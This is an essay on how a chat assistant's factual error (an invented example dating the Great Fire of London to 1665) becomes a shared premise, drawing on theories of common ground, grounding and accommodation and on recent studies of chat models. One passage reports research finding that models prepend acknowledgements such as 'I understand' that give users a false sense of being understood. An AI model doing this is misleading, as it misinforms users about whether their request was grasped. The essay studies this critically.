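# How an assistant's mistake becomes a shared premise in conversation, and how it can be repaired

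## What it means for a conversation to have shared premises

People in a conversation rely on information that each of them treats as true and assumes the others treat as true. Philosophers and linguists call this common ground. It lets a listener know who "she" is and which meeting "the meeting" is, and most remarks add something to it. Conversations with chat assistants, programs in which a language model writes the replies, work in much the same way. The model sometimes gets a fact wrong. If the user builds on the mistake, it can become part of the common ground, and after that neither side has much reason to re-examine it.

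In an invented example, a user preparing a museum timeline asks a chat assistant, "When was the Great Fire of London?" The assistant answers, "The Great Fire of London was in 1665," but the correct year is 1666. The user replies, "Right, 1665. So the fire broke out at the height of the plague, and its 350th anniversary fell in 2015."

Both of the user's additions are false, but the user reasoned well. London's plague did reach its height in 1665, and 1665 plus 350 is 2015. The only false premise is the date the assistant supplied. That date now seems more plausible than it did before, because the user has connected it to a true and well-known fact about the plague.

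### Common ground, true or false

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "common ground" to the study of language in lectures in 1967. Two people can both know something without it being common ground, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with two cases. In the first, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. In the second, she emails them together, so her visit is common ground and either man can mention it to the other without explanation.

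Most later work starts from the definition in Robert Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002). A claim is common ground when everyone in the conversation accepts it for the conversation's purposes, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Stalnaker grants that this infinite series is an idealisation. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for some reason, and believing it is only the simplest reason. Suppose Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because the drink does not matter and he can tell which man she means. It is now common ground between them that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob does not believe it.

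Under this definition, a claim can be common ground even if it is false. Some theorists have tried to define common ground as mutual knowledge, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that as too strong, since it can be common ground between two people that Napoleon was Greek. False common ground is a false claim that both sides of a conversation treat as settled.

A shared mistake is harder to notice than a mismatch in what the parties take for granted. Stalnaker calls a context with such a mismatch defective, and conversation usually exposes it. If Alice looks at the baby girl in Bob's arms and asks how old "he" is, Bob notices the mistake at once and can correct it. In the Great Fire exchange, the assistant and the user have both written 1665, so the context is not defective by Stalnaker's definition, and neither party will find a remark odd because of the date. Any correction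 has to come from outside the exchange, such as from a reference book or a colleague at the museum, or from one of the two parties rechecking the claim for some other reason.

Stalnaker defines common ground partly in terms of beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether a language model has any. The normative accounts described in the Stanford Encyclopedia avoid this problem by treating common ground as a set of commitments, like those a passenger and a taxi driver take on when the passenger gets in. On these accounts, an assistant that has asserted the date 1665 is committed to it, and a user who repeats the date takes on the same commitment, whether or not either believes it. An even weaker definition is enough for experiments, where a party treats a claim as true if it keeps answering, calculating and advising as though the claim were true. Researchers can observe this behavior in a model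 as well as in a person.

### How a claim gets in

Stalnaker (1978) proposed that the content of an assertion joins the common ground unless somebody rejects it. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, object that the listener may not have understood the assertion. Suppose Ann says to Bob, "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear her. He may hear "She's sleeping", or think that Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. In each case Ann and Bob have different ideas of what they have established, and their later remarks will widen the difference. So people do extra work to establish that the listener has understood, which Clark and Schaefer call grounding.

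They divide a contribution into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of understanding it, such as a nod, a "yeah", a repetition or a fitting next remark, and the speaker takes that evidence as good enough. The contribution is complete when both believe that the partner has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes.

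*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) illustrates this with a recorded exchange. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she answers "no". On this account, Alan uttered a perfectly good question in his first turn, the presentation phase, but had not yet succeeded in asking it. The acceptance phase includes Barbara's query and his "yeah", and it ends only when she begins her answer and he lets it stand as evidence that she understood.

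Stalnaker uses "acceptance" differently from Clark and Schaefer, and the difference matters a good deal for the Great Fire example. Stalnaker means treating a claim as true, while Clark and Schaefer mean accepting that the utterance has been understood. In their example, when Bob correctly interprets Ann's remark, they establish that he understands that Ann believes Connie is leaving, though he may still think she is mistaken.

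The exchange about the fire succeeds as grounding. The assistant presents a date, and the user shows understanding by repeating it exactly. This meets the strict standard set by a museum timeline, which needs an exact year, but it has no bearing on whether the year is right. The user also draws two conclusions from the date, which means treating it as true. The reply therefore both completes the contribution and accepts the claim in Stalnaker's sense.

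Clark and Brennan add a principle that helps explain why people don't go back to check what they have already accepted. People in conversation try to keep their joint effort low, counting all the work from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. Once they have reached the standard for acceptance, further checking adds effort with no visible benefit. This point about checking is an inference from the principle, which was developed for understanding rather than truth, but it seems fair.

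*Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, a survey of 448 papers by Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann, points out that "grounding" has two meanings. Researchers who build language software more often use it for tying words to things in the world, such as objects, images or documents. Psychologists of conversation use it for the work of reaching mutual understanding. This second sense applies to the Great Fire exchange, and it allows a date to be thoroughly grounded without having any source.

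### What a chat model works from

By default, a chat model works from the text of the conversation when it writes its next turn, whereas a person works from memory.

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, even in a chat. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes how this works. Software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with its text and a role, such as user or assistant. Before every reply, a template turns the list into one long sequence, with markers that show where each turn begins and whose it is. It then usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that last marker, according to the guide, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Training on text in this format teaches the model to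 write only the assistant's turns.

The model retains nothing of a reply after finishing it unless someone supplies it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface that other programs use to reach its Claude models as stateless, meaning the program sends the full history every time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise treats each request as independent and has developers append the model's last output to the next input. So when the user has written "Right, 1665", the model receives the question, its own wrong answer and the user's reply together as input text to continue.

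Both companies can also keep the conversation on their own servers, which appears to change little except who holds the transcript. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input. Some of its models can also take in their reasoning from previous turns, so the record may contain more than the user saw.

A message in the assistant's role may not have been written by the model. OpenAI says only that such messages are presumed to come from the model, and Anthropic tells developers that they can write these messages themselves. An experimenter can therefore put "1665" in the assistant's turn, follow it with different user replies, and compare what the model does next.

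Clark and Brennan observed that speech fades, while written messages remain for either partner to review. A user can scroll up to the assistant's first answer but seldom will. The model processes the whole transcript for every reply, as long as it still fits in the context window. Having the wrong date in the transcript each time might make the mistake easier to catch, but it also gives the model more chances to copy the date and build on it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

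The transcript doesn't record a claim's status, such as whether anyone has checked it. It shows that the assistant wrote 1665 and that the user repeated it, but the model would have to work out again at every turn that neither of them checked.

Some evidence suggests that models are bad at working out whether a user has accepted a proposal. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests models on 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down all cold sales pitches. In one version of the history the user agrees, and in another the user moves on without responding. When a matching case comes up later, the assistant should act in the first version and ask in the second, and a model scores only if it gets both right. Given the raw history of 18 sessions, four models scored between 0.03 and 0.14. When models were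 given just the proposals instead, adding a label for whether the user had accepted them raised one model's score from 0.09 to 0.34 and another's from 0.07 to 0.41, while a third stayed near zero.

These were small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better. The test also concerns permission to act, not matters of fact. Chen and colleagues use "false common ground" for carrying out a proposal that the user ignored, whereas the museum user plainly endorsed the date. Their result still bears on the transcript as a record, because these models had all the words available and did not reliably identify what the two sides had agreed.

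When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in, software replaces the full text with a summary or a few retrieved passages. In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) tested such substitutes on questions about things that speakers had earlier identified by their relation to something else, like the sofa in the room with the television. With a small model from 2024, the full transcript did best in most categories. On questions about location in one set of dialogues, for instance, it scored 0.46, against 0.34 for a summary. Summaries tended to lose the relations between things. A summary of the museum conversation could similarly keep "Great Fire: 1665" but omit that the assistant had supplied the date, leaving the model without even the means to work out where the date came from.

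### What the user's reply might change

The mistake was in the transcript before the user replied. If the user had answered "Thanks" and asked about the bakery in Pudding Lane, the assistant would still have received the sentence containing 1665 as input. The question is whether "Right, 1665" and the two conclusions drawn from it change what happens to the mistake, and if so, how.

A mistake becoming a shared premise might make no difference if the assistant's original statement already does all the harm. Research on the effect of the assistant's own words is mixed. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations, keeping the users' messages fixed and replacing the assistant's earlier replies with neutral text. Performance rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect varied by task and model. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that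 models often did about as well without their previous replies, and that removing those replies recovered some of the performance lost when mathematics problems were spread over several turns.

Neither result settles what an echo adds to the original mistake. If someone deleted the assistant's answer from the museum conversation, 1665 would still appear in the user's turn, along with claims about a plague and an anniversary that depend on it. A model might give a date more weight because the user has stated it, or because later claims depend on it. The user may also be less inclined to look the date up after saying "Right, 1665" and planning a display around it. These possibilities call for different remedies, but we couldn't tell them apart just from a conversation that ends with the wrong year on the museum wall.

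## What an acknowledgement shows, and what it does not

A user who answers "Right, 1665" has evidently read the date, but it is harder to tell whether they believe it or have even thought about it. Listeners rarely say that they understand a remark and agree with it, so speakers have to infer both from what the listener does next, and the same reply can be good evidence of understanding but poor evidence of agreement.

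### Evidence of understanding

Clark and Schaefer list five ways for a listener to show understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest. The listener can keep paying attention, start on a relevant next contribution (such as answering a question), or acknowledge the speaker with a nod or an "uh huh". The listener can also demonstrate what they took the speaker to mean by paraphrasing it, or display the speaker's words by repeating them verbatim.

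How much evidence of understanding a speaker wants depends on the purpose. Speakers tend to want telephone numbers repeated verbatim. In one recording, a speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says thanks and moves on. Each response needs weaker evidence than the one before it, so the confirmations eventually stop. Acknowledgements are also routine. In the British recordings that Clark and Schaefer used, listeners acknowledged 41% of answers, and 50% on the telephone.

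David Traum, who builds dialogue systems, doubts the ranking. In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, he argues that a demonstration is usually better evidence than a display, since a person can repeat words without understanding them. He worries more about the relevant next contribution, because the listener may have missed the earlier remark and said something that would sometimes be just as relevant without it. Both objections apply to chat. A user can type "1665" without knowing anything about that year, and a user who goes on to ask about the bakery in Pudding Lane may have skipped the date.

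All five kinds of evidence concern hearing and understanding. Clark and Schaefer describe four states that a listener can be in: not noticing that the speaker has said something, noticing it, hearing it correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. Their scale stops there. Clark's later book *Using Language* (1996) adds a step above understanding. It describes conversation as joint action on four levels, each with a part for both people:

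1. The speaker produces some behaviour and the listener attends to it.
2. The speaker presents a signal and the listener identifies it.
3. The speaker means something and the listener recognises what.
4. The speaker proposes something for the two of them to do and the listener considers it.

Evidence at one level is also evidence for the levels below, since nobody can consider a proposal without having recognised it. The reverse does not hold, because a listener can understand a proposal completely and still turn it down. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, a summer-school course (Jokinen and Traum, 2026), covers a similar scale from the linguist Jens Allwood and his colleagues. It runs from contact through perception and understanding to "attitudinal reaction", which includes agreement.

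### Traum's grounding acts

Clark and Schaefer's two phases are hard to apply while a conversation is still going on, because often only the next remark reveals whether a phase is over. Traum's alternative labels each utterance by what it contributes to grounding. Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, set out his seven acts:

| Act | What the speaker does |
|---|---|
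| Initiate | Proposes a new piece of information |
| Continue | Carries on with the same proposal |
| Acknowledge | Signals that the partner's proposal has come across |
| Repair | Corrects earlier words, or adds missing ones, in a way that changes how the listener takes them |
| Request repair | Asks the partner for such a correction or addition |
| Request acknowledgement | Tries to get the partner to acknowledge |
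| Cancel | Drops the proposal without grounding it |

They give a coded example from a game in which two people on a call compare slightly different pictures. One person initiates with "And I see one stone only." The other asks "Only one?", which is a request for repair. "Yes one big stone" is the repair, and "Okay yeah" is the acknowledgement that grounds the information. In the Great Fire exchange, the assistant's answer is the initiation and "Right, 1665" is the acknowledgement.

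Mohapatra and colleagues divide acknowledgements further. A listener can acknowledge explicitly, repeat the information back, use it in a new remark, or just move on. They then grade how firmly the pair has grounded each piece of information. A repeat earns a high grade, an explicit acknowledgement or a use earns a medium one, and moving on earns a low one, because they expect such information to be likelier to change later. Their annotators labelled the acts consistently, with a kappa of about 0.8 on both sets of dialogues. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

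"Right, 1665" would get the top grade, although that is a grade of understanding and not of confidence in the date.

The scheme also defines repair more narrowly than the Great Fire case requires. A repair in Traum's sense fixes the grounding of content and does not change content the pair has already grounded. A user's correction ten turns later, "Actually, it was 1666", therefore fits awkwardly, although the annotators did let a repair reopen grounded information. Software that searches transcripts for Traum's repairs might miss this kind of correction.

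### How speakers infer acceptance

Marilyn Walker studied this step in recordings of an American radio show on which callers asked the host, Harry, for financial advice. One caller, Ray, asks whether his mother's income from a savings certificate stops him from claiming her as a dependent. Harry says that it does. Ray repeats "it does", and Harry adds, "Yup, that knocks her out." The last two remarks add no new information. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* (Walker, 1992) calls such remarks informationally redundant and asks why people make them.

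She answers that they supply evidence, and that the amount depends on the kind. "Uh huh" shows only that the listener was attending. A repeat also shows that the listener heard the words. A paraphrase also shows which claim the listener took from them, and spelling out a consequence also shows what the listener thinks follows. Walker assumes that a conclusion is only as strong as the weakest step in the inference behind it. After Ray's repeat, Harry has evidence that Ray heard him but still has to assume that Ray took the right meaning. Her analysis therefore ranks paraphrase above repetition, as Traum does.

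Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, argues that these replies assert understanding and only imply acceptance. Two conventions support the implication. First, the recognised place to react to a claim is directly after it, at the listener's first opportunity. Second, people solving a problem together are supposed to bring up any conflict with their own beliefs as soon as they detect it. If a listener uses that first opportunity to repeat the claim without objecting, the speaker may conclude that the listener accepts it.

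The conclusion is a default that later evidence can overturn. Walker explains the practical purpose of the second convention in the earlier paper. If an objection comes late, both people have already added the claim and some of its consequences to their common ground, and they have to revise them all.

Another caller, Ruth, shows that someone can understand a proposal without accepting it. Harry would like her to put 15 thousand dollars into a two-and-a-half-year certificate. She asks, "The full 15 in a 2 and a half?" and he confirms it. "Gee," she says. "Not at my age." Her question had already established that she understood him.

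Ruth's question had a rising tone. In the 1996 study, Walker tabulated the final tone of 67 redundant remarks that came straight after the other person's claim. Just over a third of them (24) ended high, like a question, and these called the claim into doubt. She classed those that ended on a middle or low tone as acceptances. A typed echo has no tone, so the reader has to rely on a question mark, which the user may not have typed.

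A reply can also reject a claim without contradicting it. In Walker's example, one person says "There's a man in the garage" and the other answers "There's something in the garage." The answer is consistent with the claim, but the second speaker declines to confirm that it is a man. A user who responded to the assistant's date with "Yes, some time in the 1660s" might be doing the same thing, and a program that looked only for contradictions would count the reply as agreement.

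Walker's account has a difficulty when the listener knows too little to object. The museum user asked for the date because they didn't know it, so they could hardly notice a conflict with their own beliefs. The lack of an objection is evidence only that they knew of nothing that contradicted the date, not that the date is right. Walker does not draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from her second convention, and it must apply to a large share of the factual questions people ask chat assistants.

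Lascarides and Asher (2008), in *Agreement and Disputes in Dialogue*, define agreement by what speakers have publicly committed to, not by what they believe. In *Agreement, Disputes and Commitments in Dialogue*, they specify that two speakers agree on whatever follows from the commitments of both. By this definition, the pair talking about the garage agree only that something is in it.

By this definition, the assistant and the user already agree on only one of the user's two conclusions in the Great Fire exchange. Both are committed to 1665 as the date of the fire, so they agree that the 350th anniversary fell in 2015, even though the assistant never mentioned it. The remark about the plague depends on another fact that only the user has put forward, so only the user is committed to that remark until the assistant goes along with it.

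Lascarides and Asher also treat a denial as adding to the record of the conversation without erasing what came before. A chat transcript works the same way, since a later "it was 1666" leaves every earlier "1665" in place.

### Six replies to the same claim

The table lists six of the ways the museum user could have responded to the assistant's date, and what each shows about understanding and, separately, about acceptance.

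| The user's reply | Understanding | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| "OK" | The user has probably read the answer, but may have misread the date | Implied only by the lack of an objection |
| "1665?" | The user has read the figure correctly | Withheld, and the question starts a repair |
| "Right, 1665" | The user has read the figure correctly | Implied, or asserted if "right" means "correct" |
| "The year of the plague, then" | The user has read the figure and knows which year it was | Implied, about as strongly as by the echo |
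| "What else from 1665 could I show next to the fire?" | The user has read the figure and connected it with the fire | Shown by use, since the question relies on the date |
| "Thanks, I've printed the label" | The user found an answer they could use, but may have copied it wrongly | Shown by an action that costs something to undo |

A reply can rate higher in one column than in the other. "Right, 1665" is strong evidence that the user read the figure correctly, but only moderate evidence that they accept it, since people often write "right" just to mean "go on". The printed label is better evidence of acceptance than of correct reading, because few people print a date they doubt, but this user might have typed 1656. The best evidence of acceptance comes from replies that would go wrong if the claim were false.

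A user who types "1665?" may be checking that they read the answer correctly or asking whether the assistant is sure. "Yes, 1665" answers only the first question. On the radio show, speakers readily gave such confirmations. Of the 171 redundant remarks in the 1992 sample, 50 drew a response like "that's correct" and none drew a denial. A date on a screen is hard to misread, so the user is probably expressing doubt, and the assistant ought to reconsider the date before confirming it. If it only repeats the claim, the user has no more evidence than before.

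When the user asks what else to display, they take the date for granted. That question is much better evidence that they have accepted the date than one about the bakery in Pudding Lane, which would make equal sense if the assistant had never given a year. If the assistant answers without challenging the date, it lets the assumption stand, which philosophers call accommodation.

### Agreement that hides a disagreement

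Acknowledgements can also mislead when two people appear to agree but have understood different things. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, give the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it. The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, the modern software, but the lead meant an older system written in the language Lua. The transcript contains no hesitation or contradiction that would reveal the misunderstanding.

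Their method for finding such cases uses the participants' own answers as well as the transcript. A language model reads the conversation and writes a few multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed on. Each participant answers separately, and different answers suggest a possible disagreement.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. Using questions from a small model they had trained for the job, they found an average of 2.89 unvoiced disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed were genuine. With questions from GPT-5.4, which had no special training, the average was 1.89. Questions from three models together exposed 87 distinct disagreements, nearly five per meeting.

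Reading the transcript was much less effective. On invented conversations with planted disagreements, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32% when asked to list the disagreements directly and 49.5% when it wrote questions instead, the best result of any model without special training. F1 combines the share of the disagreements a model finds with the share of its findings that are right. When Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts, it reached 84%. Most of the missing information was in what the participants had kept private, and their agreement in the transcript gave little sign of it.

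The method would not detect the mistake about the Great Fire. If someone asked the user and the assistant for the year, both would presumably choose 1665, because they do agree on it. The assistant might answer differently in a new conversation without its earlier reply, but that would test its knowledge rather than what the two had agreed on.

### Who does the grounding in real chats

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measures how often users and assistants perform grounding acts in two collections of conversations with OpenAI's models, WildChat and logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compares them with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant.

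A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the turns. To check its work, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages by hand. They disagreed at first, mostly over whether a question was a clarification of something earlier or a follow-up asking for more. After discussing their disagreements and labelling again, they reached a kappa of 0.71. The model's average F1 score against their final labels was 0.75. Labels of that quality can establish large differences but not small ones.

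| | Chats with a model | Chats with a person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that repair a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User turns that reword an earlier request | 5% | 4% |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

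Shaikh and colleagues report that models clarify a third as often as people, but the people in that comparison are the models' own users. The people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so on this measure the models did no worse than humans in the same job. Other differences were larger. Users repaired misunderstandings six times as often when talking to a model, and the models were far more likely to answer at length than to ask a follow-up question. Some of this may come from the tasks, which differed across the three collections, as Shaikh and colleagues point out.

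"Repair" here mostly means that a user corrects a misread request, as in the example "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python." The user knows what they asked for and can see at once that the answer doesn't fit. They can't spot a false date this way, so the rate at which users catch factual mistakes is probably much lower than 18%.

Models also produced too many acknowledgements, such as opening with phrases like "I understand" or repeating part of the request before carrying it out. Shaikh and colleagues think this gives users a false sense of being understood, and they find it surprising given how often those users then had to repair or clarify.

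An earlier study appears to contradict this. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took human conversations in which one person was a teacher, an emotional supporter or a persuader, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next turn at each point. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act than the human turns. The researchers link this gap partly to training on human preferences. Acknowledgements were among the acts that fell most. They appeared in 12.9% of the emotional supporters' turns and about 1% of the model's.

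The 2023 study counted a turn as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, like a bare "I see", while the 2025 study also counted acknowledgements that led into an answer. Together, the results suggest that chat models rarely stop at "I see" and wait for the other person to go on, but often put an acknowledgement in front of a full answer. That kind of acknowledgement gives a user almost no evidence that the model has interpreted the request correctly, because the model produces it either way.

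Corrective user turns (repairs, rewordings or restarts) also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's opening turn was corrective was 0.12. If it was, the chance that their next turn was corrective too rose to 0.30. In Bing Chat, the figure rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding, but the numbers don't establish that one failure causes the next. Some requests are harder than others and some users are harder to please, and either would produce the same pattern. Turns that moved a conversation forward also clustered, with the chance rising from 0.32 to 0.47 in WildChat, which suggests that some conversations go well and others badly.

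Some users gave up and started a new conversation. Among people with several WildChat conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repeating or correcting an instruction from the previous half hour. Starting a new conversation at least removes the earlier mistake from the model's input, unless the user includes it again.

### Tests of whether models ask

Shaikh and colleagues used the WildChat data to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests that tests whether a model asks a question when it should. They trained a small model to predict, from a user's first message alone, what the user would do in the next turn. If the small model predicted a correction or a clarification, the assistant should ask for clarification. If it predicted a follow-up, the assistant should ask a follow-up question. The benchmark also includes requests that the assistant should just answer.

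The models tested averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They almost always answered straight away, which was right for 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the well-known models, with 27%. These scores date from publication, and the models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may be a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. A small Llama model reached 54% when a version of the prediction model signalled when to ask, which suggests that models could already ask such questions and that their main weakness was judging when to.

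It is debatable how well RIFTS identifies requests that need a clarifying question. Its prediction model scored only 0.61 overall, where guessing would score 0.5, although the benchmark keeps only requests that the model predicted confidently and correctly. RIFTS lists "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but many users would be content with a direct answer. It also tests only the first reply, before the user and the assistant have established any shared premises, so a model could get a perfect score and still never question a date it had supplied itself.

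*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied whole conversations instead. Forty people each solved a series of puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had to build the pattern from the helper's instructions, using a set of 24 pieces, many of them alike. The person was the helper in half of the pairs, and the model was the helper in the other half. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress.

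Earlier experiments with human pairs found that people who cannot see each other's work talk more and ask more questions to compensate. Without the pictures, however, these pairs used about as many words as with them, made fewer clarifications and repairs, and solved fewer puzzles. Most of their messages were acceptances such as "ok done", which signalled success even though the pattern on the board was often wrong.

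The logs contain some of the reasons. In one pair without pictures, the person asked "is that right?" after placing a piece. GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next instruction, without taking the obvious step of asking the person to describe what they had built. In another pair, the person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and the model placed the same piece the wrong way round again in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that the model accepted statements without trying to verify them and did not reliably carry a repair forward.

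The study was small, with ten people in each combination of role and view, and it had no human pairs of its own for comparison. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the findings apply to GPT-4.1 and may not hold for other models. A language model labelled the messages. The number of solved puzzles is the result that depends least on those labels, because anyone can check a solution against the target pattern.

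## How an accepted claim turns into a premise

The date 1665 was first an answer to a question, and one turn later the user was drawing conclusions from it. Several theories of conversation describe how this happens. They were written with people in mind, and they differ over what a language model would need to take part.

### An assertion as a proposal

Stalnaker models the common ground as a set of possible worlds, which he calls the context set. It contains all the ways things could be that fit what the speakers have settled so far. To assert something is to propose discarding the worlds in which it is false. Once the others accept the assertion, later stages of the conversation presuppose it, according to the summary of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics*. If C is the context set and p is the set of worlds where the claim is true, the new context set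 is C ∩ p, the worlds that belong to both.

Before the assistant answers, C includes worlds in which London burned in 1664, 1665, 1666 and so on. By answering 1665, the assistant proposes keeping only the 1665 worlds. When the user accepts this, the pair discard every other world, including the actual one. In all the remaining worlds, the 350th anniversary fell in 2015, so they will reach that answer however carefully they reason.

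A world is either in the set or out of it, so the set can't show degrees of confidence. The assistant may have had only moderate grounds for 1665, but once it and the user accept the date, they reason as if it were certain. Stalnaker describes accepting a claim as ignoring, at least for a while, the possibility that it is false.

*Stalnaker's Common Ground Model of Assertion*, an online summary of the simplest version of the theory, lists two further limits. Assertions only remove worlds and never restore them, and nothing marks which speaker a piece of information came from. Suppose the user later writes, "It was 1666." The fire was in 1665 in every world left in C, so C ∩ p is now empty. The user and assistant have to bring back worlds they had discarded before they can add the right date. People do this all the time, and fuller theories allow for it, but the simple model shows that adding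 a true date is a different operation from removing a false one.

### The scoreboard and accommodation

Claims can also enter the common ground without anyone asserting them. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) compared a conversation to a baseball game. Both have a score at every stage. In baseball the score includes runs, strikes and outs, and in conversation it includes what the speakers are presupposing. Moves change the score, which in turn determines which moves are acceptable.

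Someone who says "Even George could win" needs the others to take for granted that George is not a leading candidate. If they were not already doing so, they start to once it is said, as long as nobody objects. Lewis calls this the rule of accommodation. In baseball, by contrast, a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, because walking there does not create the fourth ball he needed. Lewis adds that accommodation happens other things being equal and "within certain limits", which he does not spell out.

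The assistant asserted the date of the fire. But if a user opened a new chat with "What should I put in a display about the 1665 fire?", they would be relying on accommodation, in which a listener accepts a premise that no one has asserted. An assistant that replied with a list of exhibits would have accepted the date in this way.

Stalnaker explains with an example why accommodation is usually reasonable. Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister. He can tell that she is taking it for granted, and he believes it too, because people generally know whether they have sisters. That is enough to make it common ground.

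The inference is only as reliable as the assumption that Alice is in a position to know. The museum user makes a similar assumption about the assistant, which is supposed to be good at dates. The assistant might in turn take a confident "Right, 1665" from someone who works on museum displays as a sign that they know the date. Each would then be deferring to the other without either having looked it up.

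In *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, Rae Langton (2015) argues that speakers can acquire authority by accommodation. She borrows an example from Richmond Thomason in which a group cannot decide where to eat. One person starts asking for suggestions, picks a restaurant and sends somebody to find cabs, and she becomes the leader because nobody objects. Langton extends the point to authority about facts. A quack who knows nothing about medicine can give effective orders if his patients go along with his show of knowledge. Langton is not writing about chatbots, but when an assistant states a year flatly, as a reference book would, a user who builds on it gives the assistant authority in the same way.

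*Lewis: Scorekeeping*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, questions how far accommodation reaches. It grants that a required presupposition might fill a gap in people's beliefs, but asks whether they would give up prior beliefs for it. A historian of Stuart London would not. The museum user asked because they didn't know, so they have the kind of gap that accommodation fills. The assistant's case is less clear, because it might well answer 1666 if someone asked it again in a new chat.

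### Why a challenge interrupts

*What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (Kai von Fintel, 2008) describes accommodation as an adjustment that happens "quietly and without fuss". Objecting to a presupposition is more disruptive. Potts, in a handout for a Stanford linguistics course, uses the sentence "Sam quit smoking." A listener can answer "No", "No, he didn't" or "I doubt it", but each reply still takes for granted that Sam used to smoke. To object to that part, the listener has to stop the conversation and raise the presupposition as a topic, as in "Just a second: Sam never smoked!"

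Linguists test whether a sentence presupposes something by asking whether a listener who was unaware of it could sensibly reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that." This version of the test is from *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* and is adapted from von Fintel's 2004 work.

Suppose the museum user asks, "Did the 1665 fire end the plague?" The assistant could answer "No" and carefully explain why epidemics decline, but leave the date uncorrected. That answer might even make the date seem more reliable, because the assistant has just shown that it is willing to correct the user.

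Among people, a doubtful presupposition often comes to light when someone reacts to it as news by saying "I didn't know that". In the museum conversation, the date is not news to either party, since the assistant supplied it and the user repeated it. The only objection left is "Wait, the fire was in 1666", which requires someone to know the right year or look it up.

Langton calls this kind of objection blocking. A presupposition goes through as long as nobody blocks it with something like "What do you mean, even George?" Langton's later *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech* (2026) distinguishes two ways of countering false or harmful speech: contradicting it, or undermining the power that makes it harmful. The second is much easier for the museum user, who can't contradict the date without knowing the right one but could ask, "Where did you get that?" This question challenges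 the assistant's standing as a source and requires no knowledge of the seventeenth century.

### What each party is committed to

Commitment accounts describe the same process without mentioning beliefs. Around 1970, the logician Charles Hamblin modeled each speaker in a dialogue as having a "commitment store", a public list of the statements the speaker has made or conceded. Bart Geurts (2019) built a general theory of communication on the similar idea that a speaker who asserts something becomes committed to the hearer to act in line with it.

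Software can keep such a list for a language model. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 political debates between people and models in various pairings, while a program tracked each side's commitments. The program added propositions to a speaker's list when the speaker made a claim, gave a reason or conceded the opponent's claim, and removed a proposition when the speaker retracted it. A debate ended if a speaker conceded the opponent's opening claim or retracted their own. The program could use these rules to determine a winner without settling whether the models believed what they wrote.

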